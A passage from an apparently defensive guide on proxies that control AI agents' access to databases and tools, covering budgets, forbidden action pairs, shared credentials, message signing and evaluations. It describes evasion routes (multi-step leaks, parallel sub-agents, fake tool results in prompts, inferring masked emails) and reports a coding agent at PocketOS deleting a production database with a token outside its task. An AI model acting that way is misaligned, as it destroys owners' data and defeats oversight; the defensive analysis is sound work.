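A session budget limits what an agent can do across multiple calls. In Muruaga's design, each session covers one task. The company sets the limits at the start, and the agent can't change them. They can cover the total effect of the agent's actions, the number of irreversible actions, the computing cost and the number of times agents delegate work. With a budget of ten deleted orders per session, the proxy would allow the first batch of ten deletions and block the second. OBPE's design includes a similar rule, but the public prototype doesn't implement it.

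Sub-agents have to share the budget of the agent that starts them. If the coding agent deletes six orders and then starts another agent, Muruaga's rules allow the new agent to delete at most four more. The proxy should keep one count for the whole session, because otherwise two sub-agents started together could each delete four.

Budgets don't help when the danger lies in a combination of different actions. An agent may have permission to read customer records and permission to send messages outside the company. Using both lets it send the customer records out, and neither call breaks a rule on its own. Muruaga's remedy, which he calls composition closure, works like this:

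1. The company assigns every tool to a type of action, such as "read confidential" or "send outside".
2. It lists pairs of types that no session may combine.
3. The proxy records each type of action that a session has used.
4. Before it allows a call, the proxy checks whether that call would complete a forbidden pair.

An agent could leak records in three steps without using any forbidden pair, by reading them, writing them to another file and then sending them in an internal message. To catch such leaks, Muruaga adds ordered sequences, which the proxy detects even if the agent performs unrelated actions between the steps.

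Muruaga proves that no series of allowed calls can produce a forbidden result if the proxy checks calls one at a time and, for each forbidden result, the list contains at least one pair of calls needed to produce it. If the proxy checks simultaneous requests from two sub-agents in parallel, one could read the records while the other sends a message, because neither check would find the other action in the history. The complete list blocked all 544 simulated data thefts in a test set, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair.

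The same tests show why a company also needs rules on arguments. Of 510 direct-harm attacks, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because they needed only one permitted action. If payments are permitted, for example, a payment to the wrong account will go through unless a rule checks the account number.

Forbidden pairs can also block legitimate work. A ban on reading customer orders and then sending data outside would stop Dana's agent from posting its findings about the refunds to the bug tracker, which belongs to another company. Muruaga lets the person who starts the session declare its purpose, and a declaration can exempt specific pairs. In tests on ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, his controls still reduced agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved held actions, and by 13.9 when nobody did. The attacks and tasks were synthetic,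 and he wrote the restrictions for each set himself.

Rules that track the data itself could be more precise. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks where sensitive arguments came from, and VIGIL, which checks how values pass from one call to another. Such a rule could let Dana's agent post an error code but not a customer's address. But it works only when the monitor can observe the data moving, and an agent can reword what it has read before sending it.

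A series of harmless-looking queries can also reveal a hidden value. In one OBPE trial, the proxy concealed email addresses but still let the agent search by them and reported how many records matched. The agent searched for "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one each, so it learned a good deal about addresses it never received. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, or limiting the number of such queries, but they didn't test these defenses.

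All of these rules depend on how long the proxy keeps its history. Muruaga's history covers one session, so an agent that reads customer records in one session and sends them out in the next breaks no rule. The nightly agent starts a new session every night. Dana's company could keep a longer history under that agent's own name, and forbid the agent to send data outside while it still holds anything it read on earlier nights.

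## What the proxy cannot tell when agents share a credential

When two agents, or an agent and a person, share a credential, the log doesn't show which of them sent a command. The proxy has to apply the same rules to both, and an administrator can't cut off one without the other. How much this matters depends on who shares the credential.

### Who shares with whom

If Dana's coding agent uses her session, timing may be the only clue to which of them acted. Forty queries in one second are probably the agent's, but a single deletion could be from either. The rule that would hold the agent's larger deletions for approval also doesn't apply. An administrator can end the session to stop the agent, but that logs Dana out too. When she signs in again, the agent may inherit the new session. To stop only the agent, someone has to stop the program on her laptop.

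When the nightly agent and the reporting agent share the service account "orders-batch", disabling it stops both jobs, though no person loses access. The shared account also tends to accumulate permissions because, as hoop.dev's *Non-human identity vs shared service accounts* points out, widening them is easier than working out which program needs what. Companies also put off changing the password because they have to update every program that uses it at the same time.

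The support team's agent has its own identity, so the proxy can distinguish it from other agents, but it can't tell which person is directing it. If a trainee and a supervisor each ask the agent for a customer's address, both requests reach the proxy from "support-agent", so the proxy can't enforce a rule that gives addresses only to supervisors. If the trainee misuses the agent, an administrator can remove them from the chat channel, but the proxy can stop them only by disabling the agent for the whole team.

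### Twelve agents and a deleted table

These kinds of sharing can occur together. Suppose five engineers have started 12 agents that all use the account "orders-batch". Dana started four, and her four colleagues started two each. At 2:13 one morning, an agent deletes the refunds table. The log records the time, the command and the account.

Any of the 12 agents could have sent the command on behalf of any of the five engineers. If the engineers know the password, one of them could also have typed the command, so there are 17 possible senders. Other records may shorten the list. For example, if the agents run on different machines, the network address may identify the machine.

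If the company changes the password, all 12 agents stop, including the 11 that did nothing wrong. The company then has to distribute the new password so that those 11 can resume work. Until someone finds out which agent deleted the table, that agent may get the new password too.

Separate credentials reduce both numbers. Counting only the agents and the people who started them, the results are:

| Arrangement | Agents under suspicion | People who may have started the agent | Agents stopped by disabling the credential |
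|---|---|---|---|
| One account for all 12 agents | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| One account per engineer, with the deletion under Dana's | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One identity per agent, with a token that also names the engineer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Separate identities might also have prevented the deletion. If only one of the 12 agents needed to delete tables, the proxy could have refused that command from the other 11.

If the log names a single agent, investigators can start with that agent's records instead of the records of all twelve. They still have to find out why the table was deleted. The agent might have made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's message, or someone might have stolen its credential.

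### When a server reuses one caller's authorization

Agents can also share a credential without anyone intending it. Suppose the company runs one MCP server that connects all its agents to the bug tracker. Dana's agent uses it first, so Dana signs in to the tracker, and the server stores her token. When the reporting agent later calls a tool on the same server, the server uses Dana's token without checking who made the call, and the tracker receives a valid request in Dana's name.

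Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this flaw caller identity confusion. It can occur without a stolen credential. They blame the way developers write servers, not the MCP specification, which lets a server keep an authorization for later calls but doesn't prescribe how to tie it to a caller. Storing the authorization saves users from signing in repeatedly. Calls also reach the server through a language model, which doesn't reliably pass on the user's identity.

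The proxy can correctly identify the reporting agent, allow the call and log the agent's name. But if the server keeps the tokens, the proxy cannot detect that the server then used Dana's token.

To measure the problem, Huang and colleagues built an analyzer, MCPAuthChecker, that examines a server's source code:

1. It finds the code that runs when a tool call arrives. Developers register tools in different ways, so the analyzer recognizes seven patterns. It uses CodeQL, a system for searching code by its structure.
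2. It follows the function calls from there to sensitive operations, such as running a program, opening a file or contacting another service.
3. It looks for authorization checks along each path. It determines whether the server checks every call or only the first, and whether the result depends on the caller.
4. If the code contains authorization logic but its effect is unclear, the analyzer runs the server locally and calls the tool. If the operation succeeds without an authorization failure, it concludes that the tool works under whatever authorization the server already has.

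They tested the analyzer on 100 randomly chosen projects, whose tools they had reviewed by hand. It detected 92.3% of the authorization checks in the Python projects and 90.1% in the JavaScript and TypeScript ones. When it misses a check, it may wrongly classify a secure server as vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues then applied it to 6,137 public MCP servers and classified 2,846 of them, or 46.4%, as vulnerable. Adding up the figures they give for each category of server produces these totals:

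| What the analyzer found | Servers | Share of all 6,137 |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 | 20.8% |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 | 3.9% |
| Checks while the server runs that depend on stored state or are incomplete | 1,639 | 26.7% |

The groups overlap, so their counts add up to more than 2,846. Dana's stored tracker token belongs in the second row, by far the smallest, though some servers in the third row may reuse authorization in a similar way. A server in the first row may have no earlier caller's authorization to reuse, and carries out requests from anyone who can reach it. The 46.4% is therefore better understood as measuring weak authorization in general, not just caller identity confusion.

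The same breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. If the analyzer couldn't classify those, about 53% of the rest (2,846 of 5,400) would be vulnerable. The analyzer rated 34.8% of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) as secure, compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer.

None of these figures gives the share of companies at risk. Huang and colleagues examined public code and ran tests on their own machines, not on servers in use. The count includes both MCP servers that accept connections over a network and those that one client starts as a local process on one laptop, where there may never be a second caller. A company may also have put its own access checks in front of a server whose code has none.

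The study also counts projects rather than installations, so the share of vulnerable installations could be higher or lower than 46.4%. About 85% of the servers had 50 or fewer stars, so some may have hardly any users, while hundreds of companies could be using a single flawed server.

In a smaller check, Huang and colleagues looked for a more serious problem, authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. They found such flaws in eight (9%) of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars. Two of the eight already had public vulnerability numbers, and the latest release of a third had fixed the flaw.

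To fix caller identity confusion, Huang and colleagues recommend that a server open a separate session for each caller, keep the authorization inside that session and check every call against it. Their code example identifies a client by comparing its name with a stored one. A name is easy to copy, so Dana's company should make the client prove its identity, for example with a key-bound token. If the company can't change the server's code, it could run a separate copy of the server for each engineer and let only that engineer's agents connect to it.

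### How many companies share credentials

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey from January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security practices. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Asked how an agent's identity is "typically represented when it performs an action", 43% of respondents reported a shared or generic service account and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 52% reported the identity of an application or workload, 36% reported a dedicated identity for the agent, and 12% were unsure.

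Those answers add up to 174%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one. The 43% is the share of respondents who reported shared accounts for at least some agents, not the share of agents that use them. Because the answers can overlap, adding the 43% and 31% doesn't show that 74% of companies share credentials. Some of the 52% may also have agents that share credentials, since several agents can run under one workload identity.

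The figure was much lower when the survey asked how companies typically determine an agent's access. Only 11% of respondents chose a shared or generic account, while 23% chose the permissions of the person making the request and 18% chose the agent's own permissions. All the answers to this question total just under 100%, so respondents probably had to choose one. Shared accounts appear to be common, but relatively few companies use them as the main basis for deciding what an agent may do.

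The attribution figures also depend on how the question is worded. Only 32% could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary describes the other 68% as unable to do so clearly, although some may manage it reasonably well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever initiated it, but only 25% agreed strongly. Strata (2026), an identity software company, cites a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey with a stricter test, in which 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

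Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for Baron's survey and helped write the questionnaire. Aembit benefits if companies seem unprepared, though that doesn't make the answers wrong. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and Baron doesn't describe this one as random. The survey is good evidence that many companies share credentials among agents, but its estimate of exactly how many is weak.

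It also suggests that some companies can't easily cut off one agent. To limit an agent's access, 49% said they disable the identity it uses, which also stops any other agents sharing that identity. Another 42% said they shut down the computing environment the agent runs in, which can spare agents running elsewhere but leaves the shared credential valid.

### A borrowed token at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, at length.

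According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it also gave authority over everything else, including deleting volumes, and that Railway didn't warn him.

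The deletion took nine seconds, with no confirmation prompt. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the agent deleted those too. Crane later confirmed that PocketOS had recovered the data.

Crane could attribute the deletion because he knew which agent had been working, and it reported the deletion when he asked. If several agents had been able to read that file, the token would not have shown which one used it. The more serious problem was that Railway accepted the same token for changing a domain and for destroying a database, so it had no basis for treating the agent differently from the tool Crane had made the token for.

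Giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped it from picking up the other token. PocketOS also needed to keep that token out of the agent's reach, for instance in a credential broker, or use one that worked only for domains.

A delay would also have helped. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab describes a 48-hour grace period before the company deletes a volume. He lists it among the protections in the tools that people click through, and notes that agents tend to use the API and MCP instead.

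Crane's post is one side's account, although he quotes Railway's chief executive as replying that such a deletion shouldn't have been possible. In a similar case at Amazon's cloud business the previous December, a coding agent with an engineer's full credentials took down a cost-reporting service in one region for 13 hours, according to Docker, which sells tools for isolating software. Amazon attributed the outage to user error.

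### Separate names in front of one account

A company can still distinguish agents that share a database account if each one presents its own credential to the proxy. With hoop.dev's gateway, each agent signs in under its own name through the company's identity provider. The gateway keeps the database password and uses the same database account for all of them. The company can then write rules for each agent, record which one sent each query, and disable one without affecting the rest.

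The only account in the database's own log is still the proxy's, as with a credential broker. Huang and colleagues describe the same effect with MCP servers, where the systems behind a server can identify only that server.

An investigator who starts with the database log has to find the matching entry in the proxy's log. Timestamps alone may not identify the right entry if three agents sent commands in the same second. The proxy could add a request number to each query as a comment, provided the database logs comments. A deletion in the database log with no matching entry in the proxy's log would suggest that someone had used the shared account without going through the proxy.

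The database also can't apply different rules to different agents. Some databases can restrict each user to certain rows, but here all the agents share one account. If the proxy misreads a query, the database may allow anything that account can do. The company can reduce this risk by giving the proxy two accounts, one read-only and one that can also write, and using the second only for agents that need to make changes.

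hoop.dev considers a shared account acceptable for an agent only if exactly one program uses it, its permissions are narrow, and the company accepts that the log will identify nothing more specific than the account. It sells a gateway, so it has an interest in a strict rule. Identical copies of an agent that only reads a public price list are a reasonable exception, because stopping all of them would do little harm. The case for separate names is much stronger when agents read customers' data or change anything.

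### Signing each message

When several people direct the same agent, giving each agent its own name doesn't show which person sent an instruction. The proxy needs evidence of who sent it, and the agent's own claim isn't enough, because the support agent may accept a trainee's claim to be the supervisor.

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, has each person sign every message to the agent. Each user has a secret key, and the user's software calculates a short code, or tag, from that key and five pieces of information:

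```text
tag = HMAC-SHA256(user's key,
        {user, session, SHA-256(message), nonce, time})
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard calculation that produces a tag nobody can work out without the key. SHA-256 gives a fingerprint of the message, so any change to the text makes the tag invalid. The nonce is a random value that the gateway accepts only once.

When a message arrives, the gateway checks that it is no more than 300 seconds old by default, that the tag is correct, and that nobody has used the nonce before. It then links the session to the user who signed the message. Each tool call must include the identifier of the session's latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the person who signed that message. The trainee's claim to be a supervisor has no effect because the trainee doesn't have the supervisor's key.

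Kodathala compared three sets of rules on nine cases adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email, chat and shell access. The full design blocked all nine. Rules based only on the content of each call blocked four. In the other five, impostors used tools that the owner legitimately needed, and those rules could only allow a tool for everyone or for nobody. Rules based only on delegation tokens blocked none, but Kodathala notes that such tokens normally work alongside other rules.

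The test covered only nine cases, and Kodathala reimplemented the alternatives instead of running the original products, but the comparison does isolate what the signatures add. In another test, the gateway blocked every dangerous call from 15 language models. That result doesn't show what the signatures add, because Kodathala had fixed the caller's role as a non-owner and the rules denied the tools to that role.

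A signature identifies who wrote to the agent, but not which text made it act, so a call prompted by an instruction hidden in a refund report would still carry Dana's authority. Kodathala's test on simulated banking tasks had the same limitation, because the user and the injected text shared one identity. In that test, a list of approved payees helped block all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also stopped one legitimate payment to a new payee.

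The design would also prevent the support team from holding one continuous session with the agent in its shared channel, because the gateway links a session to the first person who signs a message in it and rejects messages from anyone else. Each member would need a separate session, and the agent would have to keep its answers out of the channel.

The company also needs to protect the keys, because if Dana's coding agent can use her signing key, it can write itself an instruction and sign it as her. The company could keep the key on her phone or on a physical security key that she has to touch, but signing every message that way would soon become tiresome.

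The gateway also has a copy of each key, because it checks a message by calculating the same tag. Whoever controls the gateway could therefore create a message that appears to come from Dana. The company can use the signatures to establish who sent what only if it trusts its gateway, and an outside auditor would have to trust it too. For companies that need outside proof, Kodathala suggests a different kind of signature, which each user would make with a private key that the gateway doesn't have. This requires more key management and makes checking slower.

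### Agents in one process

Kodathala's gateway gives one token to the runtime, the program that carries out the agents' tool calls. If Dana runs a bug finder and a summarizer in the same runtime, their calls arrive with the same token and can cite the same signed message. The gateway can establish that the calls are for Dana, but it can't determine which agent made them.

The same runtime might also serve Dana and a colleague in separate sessions. The gateway then relies on the runtime to attach each call to the right session. If a fault or an intruder caused the runtime to put the colleague's request in Dana's session, the gateway would apply Dana's permissions to it.

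The runtime could add a label such as "agent: summarizer" to each request. The label would help an engineer find a bug, but it would be a poor basis for permissions because any code in the process could write the same label.

As with key-bound tokens, the proxy can reliably distinguish two agents only if each runs in its own process or container and can't use the other's credential. This separation takes more memory and setup, and is awkward when an agent starts dozens of short-lived helpers. Without it, the proxy should treat everything in the process as one caller, with one set of permissions and one budget, and the company should expect to stop all of it at once.

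Dana could leave the bug finder and the summarizer in the same container while both only read bug reports. If the bug finder later needed to change orders, she should move it to its own container first. Otherwise the summarizer, which reads text from customers all day, would also be able to change orders.

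## Testing whether the control works

A proxy can let a forbidden command through even when every setting looks right. The company therefore has to send commands that should fail and ordinary work that should succeed, then check what reaches the database. Published evaluations of aiAuthZ and OBPE show how much such tests can establish, but in both cases the developers tested their own system. Kodathala wrote and tested aiAuthZ alone, and Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda, which uses OBPE in production.

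### Fifteen models and eight attacks

For the main test of aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, Kodathala adapted eight attack scenarios from the *Agents of Chaos* study. Each scenario gave a model dangerous tools, and two scenarios hid the attack in material the model retrieved. Kodathala ran each scenario five times on each of 15 models, with different settings for randomness. He counted an attempt if a model made the dangerous call in any of the five runs, so the figures overstate how often a model would make the call in a single run.

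Anthropic's Fable 5 never attempted a dangerous call. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each attempted dangerous calls in five of the eight scenarios, and Opus 4.8, the most expensive model per case, did so in four. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios because its provider limited access. Across all 116 combinations of model and scenario, the models attempted 44 dangerous calls, and the gateway blocked them all.

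That result follows from the caller's fixed role (see the previous section). Since the gateway refuses any tool that its rules don't allow for that role, 150 models would have produced the same zero. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the benefit is consistency, because the gateway's results stayed the same even though the models varied widely. A company could therefore change models without weakening this rule. However, a gateway that refused every call would also have scored perfectly, because the test included no calls that it should have allowed.

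The comparison of nine cases in the previous section is more informative about what identity adds. But its zero result for delegation tokens also follows from the setup, because a token that records who delegated to whom contains no rule about files or recipients.

The original study had eleven cases. Kodathala left two out of the comparison because authorization can't address them. In one, an owner orders a destructive action they are entitled to order, and in the other, a model provider suppresses content. In a separate run of all eleven cases with six models, no model made a dangerous call in three of the nine cases kept for the comparison. In the content-suppression case, all six models made a risky call and the gateway blocked all six, although the failure was outside its scope. A count of blocked calls can therefore include blocks that have little to do with the problem under test.

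### What the payee list cost

Kodathala also used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads during simulated work. Each of two models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, was tested on 20 combinations of a user's task and a hidden instruction. The gateway's main rule allowed payments only to known payees.

The signatures played no part in this result, so any proxy with the same list would have blocked the same seven calls, which included payments and changes to scheduled transfers. Without the gateway, neither model completed the attacker's goal in any of its 20 runs, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent.

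The gateway also reduced the share of tasks the models completed. With no attack present, both models completed 100% of the tasks without the gateway and 80% with it, because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. That one payment lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, so there were presumably only five such tasks, and 80% is a very rough estimate. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% of its tasks without the gateway and 40% with it. A company could avoid some of this loss by holding the first payment to a new payee for approval instead of refusing it.

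### Redpanda's 3,621 trials

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track software work and IT requests. They used two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, in 17 combinations of model and controls. They ran every task three times in each combination, for a total of 3,621 trials.

The main comparison tested agents given six written data-handling rules, with and without OBPE. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change reached the simulated system. The researchers checked for these events in recorded traffic and stored data, and used another language model to judge whether the agent had done its task.

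| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change reached the system | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Agents with written rules revealed an exact protected value in 3.7% of their answers, compared with 27.5% for agents without them. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials with the rules, only slightly less often than the 55.1% without them. The rules mostly led agents to withhold data they should never have received, so a test that checks only the answers could make the problem look nearly solved.

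The 71 tasks fell into 35 groups of related scenarios, the largest containing 12 tasks. To stop large groups from dominating, Millstone and colleagues weighted each group equally and estimated that OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). This estimate is a better guide to OBPE's effect across different situations than the raw difference of 57.4 points.

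A further test with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, added OBPE's controls in stages. With only the controls on which calls and records to allow, 46.7% of trials had no failures. Removing protected fields from permitted records raised that to 69.4%, hiding other fields and guarding changes raised it to 88.6%, and masking sensitive patterns inside free text raised it to 100%. For Dana's company, this suggests that limiting which orders an agent may read is not enough if those orders also contain customers' private details.

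In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker that could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without OBPE and in 2 of 227 with it. It didn't know how OBPE worked, so an informed attacker might do better.

### Less work completed, more of it safe

OBPE lowered the share of tasks that agents fulfilled but raised the share they completed safely and usefully. This is possible because "fulfilled" counts any task the agent did as asked, including one the policy should have stopped. A "safe and useful" completion also requires that the agent use the expected tool, avoid all three failures described above, and not disclose a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

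At the rates in the table, agents without OBPE would fulfill about 79 of 100 tasks, but only 22 would be safe and useful. With OBPE they would fulfill about 61, of which 59 would be safe and useful. The company would get 18 fewer finished tasks but 37 more safe and useful ones. If each group of scenarios counts equally, the gain in safe and useful completions is smaller, at 21.8 points.

The choice of tasks explains much of the fall in fulfillment. The policy was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, and the judge counted none of those 12 as fulfilled. Agents fulfilled 90.0% of the five tasks that OBPE was supposed to pass unchanged and 71.7% of the 54 in which it was supposed to alter something. Together these give the overall rate:

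```text
(5 × 90.0% + 54 × 71.7% + 12 × 0%) / 71 = 60.9%
```

An agent that completed every permitted task would have scored only 59 out of 71, or 83.1%. The rest of the shortfall may have come from altered responses that left agents without information they needed, but agents also fail some tasks when nothing restricts them. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

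The judgments of useful work are also less certain than the failure counts. The two judging models agreed on fulfillment 87.2% of the time, and nobody checked their disagreements by hand. The gain in safe and useful completions was 19.1 points under the second judge, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

### Addresses the agents worked out

In four of 1,065 trials with the full set of OBPE controls, the final answer contained an exact email address that the agent had never received. The agents worked out the addresses from people's names and their organization's usual address format. If a company's addresses all follow the form "first name, dot, last name", an agent that can read a name can write the address.

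Two of those four trials were in the main comparison and account for its 0.2% failure rate. OBPE had correctly removed the address from the response, but a removed value can still be inferred. Dana's company would have to hide the names as well, or accept that such addresses aren't secret. The failure rate also omits the leak through row counts described earlier, because the automatic check covered only exact values and forbidden changes. Only the judges looked for facts disclosed in other ways.

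In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated systems mishandled a search that combined the agent's conditions with OBPE's, and in 65 of those the search became too broad. When Millstone and colleagues excluded all 116 trials, the estimated reduction in failures changed only slightly, from 41.2 points to 40.5. However, OBPE's design requires a connector to prevent exactly this kind of failure, and it occurred in a test environment that the developers had built themselves.

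### What the evaluations leave out

Neither evaluation measured how well a proxy protects a working company. Kodathala ran the gateway live, but only on a small scale. A model tried four dangerous calls over MCP, and the gateway blocked all four. When run on a separate virtual machine, the gateway also rejected a shell command sent on behalf of someone who wasn't the owner. Millstone and colleagues based their design on Redpanda's production system but used no production data as evidence. Other new gateways are at a similar stage. For example, *KedgeFlow* (2026) reports tests on one workstation against a simulated target and leaves connections to production systems for later.

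The tests also held the rules and tools fixed, but companies add tools, change people's roles and rewrite rules under pressure. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start sending data to an outside service without any change to its name or arguments. A rule that was correct in July could then permit a disclosure in September, because the proxy would receive the same call in both months.

The full delay is unknown as well. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for the decision alone, without the network trip to a gateway on another machine. Millstone and colleagues did not measure delay. For a rival product that consults a cloud service, the reported median is 53 milliseconds per check. Dana would hardly notice that, because the models in the aiAuthZ test took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds to respond. If the nightly agent made 3,000 calls one after another, checks of that length would add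 about 159 seconds.

### Attacks from a public contest

In a more realistic test, people competed for prizes totaling $6,500 by trying to trick an agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, with and without a check between the model and the payment tool. The check implements the Open Agent Passport, which inspired the argument-only rival in the aiAuthZ comparison.

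At the levels where the bank allowed payments to only some recipients, models without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297 trials. They successfully paid a permitted recipient in 25,370 of those trials, so the check was not simply refusing every payment.

Most of the 140 forbidden payments came from attackers writing a fake tool result into their message, which made it look as though the bank had already verified the recipient. This worked on seven of the models. The check compared the recipient in the payment call with the approved list and did not use the conversation, so the fake result had no effect on the check.

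This is consistent with the aiAuthZ comparison, in which rules on arguments missed five cases of impersonation. A rule that checks the recipient against an approved list can block payments to other accounts, but it doesn't verify who requested the payment.

The contest attacks are more realistic than scenarios a developer writes, but the evidence isn't independent because Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check. Others can repeat most of the analysis using the published data. Every request came from an attacker, so the study doesn't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment.

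### Four tests for the company's own system

Dana's company can learn more about its own proxy from a few well-designed tests than from these percentages. It should run them on a copy of the orders database with invented customers, and judge the results by what happened in that copy, because the proxy's log could record a refusal even though the change reached the database by another route. For the same reason, Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured effects from saved files and received requests, independently of the controls' logs.

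The company should test the proxy by sending it forbidden calls directly with the agent's credential, instead of waiting for a model to make them. In one of Kodathala's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a malicious instruction in a log of about 500 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) but followed it in logs of 4,000 or more. A tester who used only the short log would have learned nothing about the proxy, because the model never made the call.

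**A direct connection must fail.** The tester opens a shell where the agent runs and tries to query the database without going through the proxy. The password has to be valid, because a wrong one would fail even if the route were open. The same query should then succeed through the proxy, which shows that the database was not simply down. The tester should repeat the direct attempt on reporting copies, backups and the addresses of the MCP servers.

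**Two agents must appear as two callers.** When Dana's bug finder reads invented order 9001 and her summarizer reads order 9002, the log should attribute each read to the right agent. The agents might supply those names themselves, so the tester should give the summarizer the bug finder's label and check that the log still identifies it as the summarizer. If the tester then blocks the bug finder, the summarizer should keep working.

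A shared MCP server needs a separate check for caller identity confusion. In this check, one user, Dana, signs in to the bug tracker through the server, and then a test user's agent calls the same tool without signing in. If the server returns Dana's issues, it has reused her authorization.

**A disabled user's agent must stop.** The company creates a test employee and starts an agent that reads one order every ten seconds in that person's name. It then disables the account at the identity provider and measures the time until the agent is first refused. The company should decide beforehand how long a delay it will accept. If the proxy accepts each access token until it expires, an agent with a 24-hour token could keep working for up to a day.

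*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of authorization as underdeveloped and proposes a harder version in which the agent saves its credentials and tries them again after the company revokes them. The tester should also include any sub-agents and calls waiting for approval. Zhou and Zhang warn that revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The tester can check for this by starting a slow update just before disabling the account and seeing whether it finishes.

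**Ordinary work must still succeed.** The company could collect 50 jobs that people and agents did last month, record the correct result for each, and run them with the rules on and off. It should count jobs that the proxy wrongly refused separately from those that failed through the agent's own mistakes. The runs will also show which permissions no job used, and the company can consider removing them.

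Strict controls can fail this last test. When Singh and Srinivasa confined a coding agent to a restrictive sandbox, they observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Having a separate program deliver approved requests restored the legitimate uploads, but the program also sent out secrets because it checked each request's destination but not its contents.

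The company should measure this disruption by counting unfinished jobs rather than refusals, because agents can retry a blocked action many times. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under restrictions derived from NIST guidance, and agents were blocked at least once in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials in which the network refused a connection averaged 10.5 such refusals, so much of the total came from agents trying again.

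The company should repeat all four tests whenever it changes the rules, the proxy, a tool or the way an agent runs. It can also check the tests themselves by deliberately introducing faults. Millstone and colleagues did this with OBPE, and their test suite caught all 23 faults that changed OBPE's behavior. In the test system, Dana's company could remove the nightly agent's ban on deletions and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, none of them checks the ban.

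### How little zero failures prove

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same call, so one attempt can establish how the proxy treats that call. Tests that depend on a model's choices, or on which attack someone thinks of, need statistics. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, with 95% confidence:

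```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

In the AgentDojo test, no attack succeeded against aiAuthZ in 20 runs with each model, but the true failure rate for each could still be near 15%. To claim a rate below 1%, the company would need about 300 trials with no successful attacks.

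Those trials have to be independent, and running one prompt 300 times mostly tests that one prompt. Uchibeke's 69,297 clean trials would put the limit at about 0.004% if they were independent, but they came from only 790 contest sessions. Counting sessions instead gives a limit of 3/790, or 0.38%, which is nearly 90 times higher and easier to defend.

Zero failures also don't show that a control works if the test gave it nothing to block. In one experiment in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), none of the models attempted the attacker's goal in any of 209 scored cases, including those with no access control, so the result reflects the models' behavior rather than the access rules. In the same study, writes outside the task's permissions gave more evidence about the rules. Without any control, 57 of these writes went through, while the access rules denied all 98 that reached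 them.

Even a sound limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who finds a method that works will use it again, so a system that failed in 1% of trials can fail more often in practice. In Uchibeke's data, one contest session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. Once the company has run a few hundred trials without a failure, it will usually learn more by inviting someone new to attack the system than by repeating the same attacks.

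## Tracing an action and cutting off an agent

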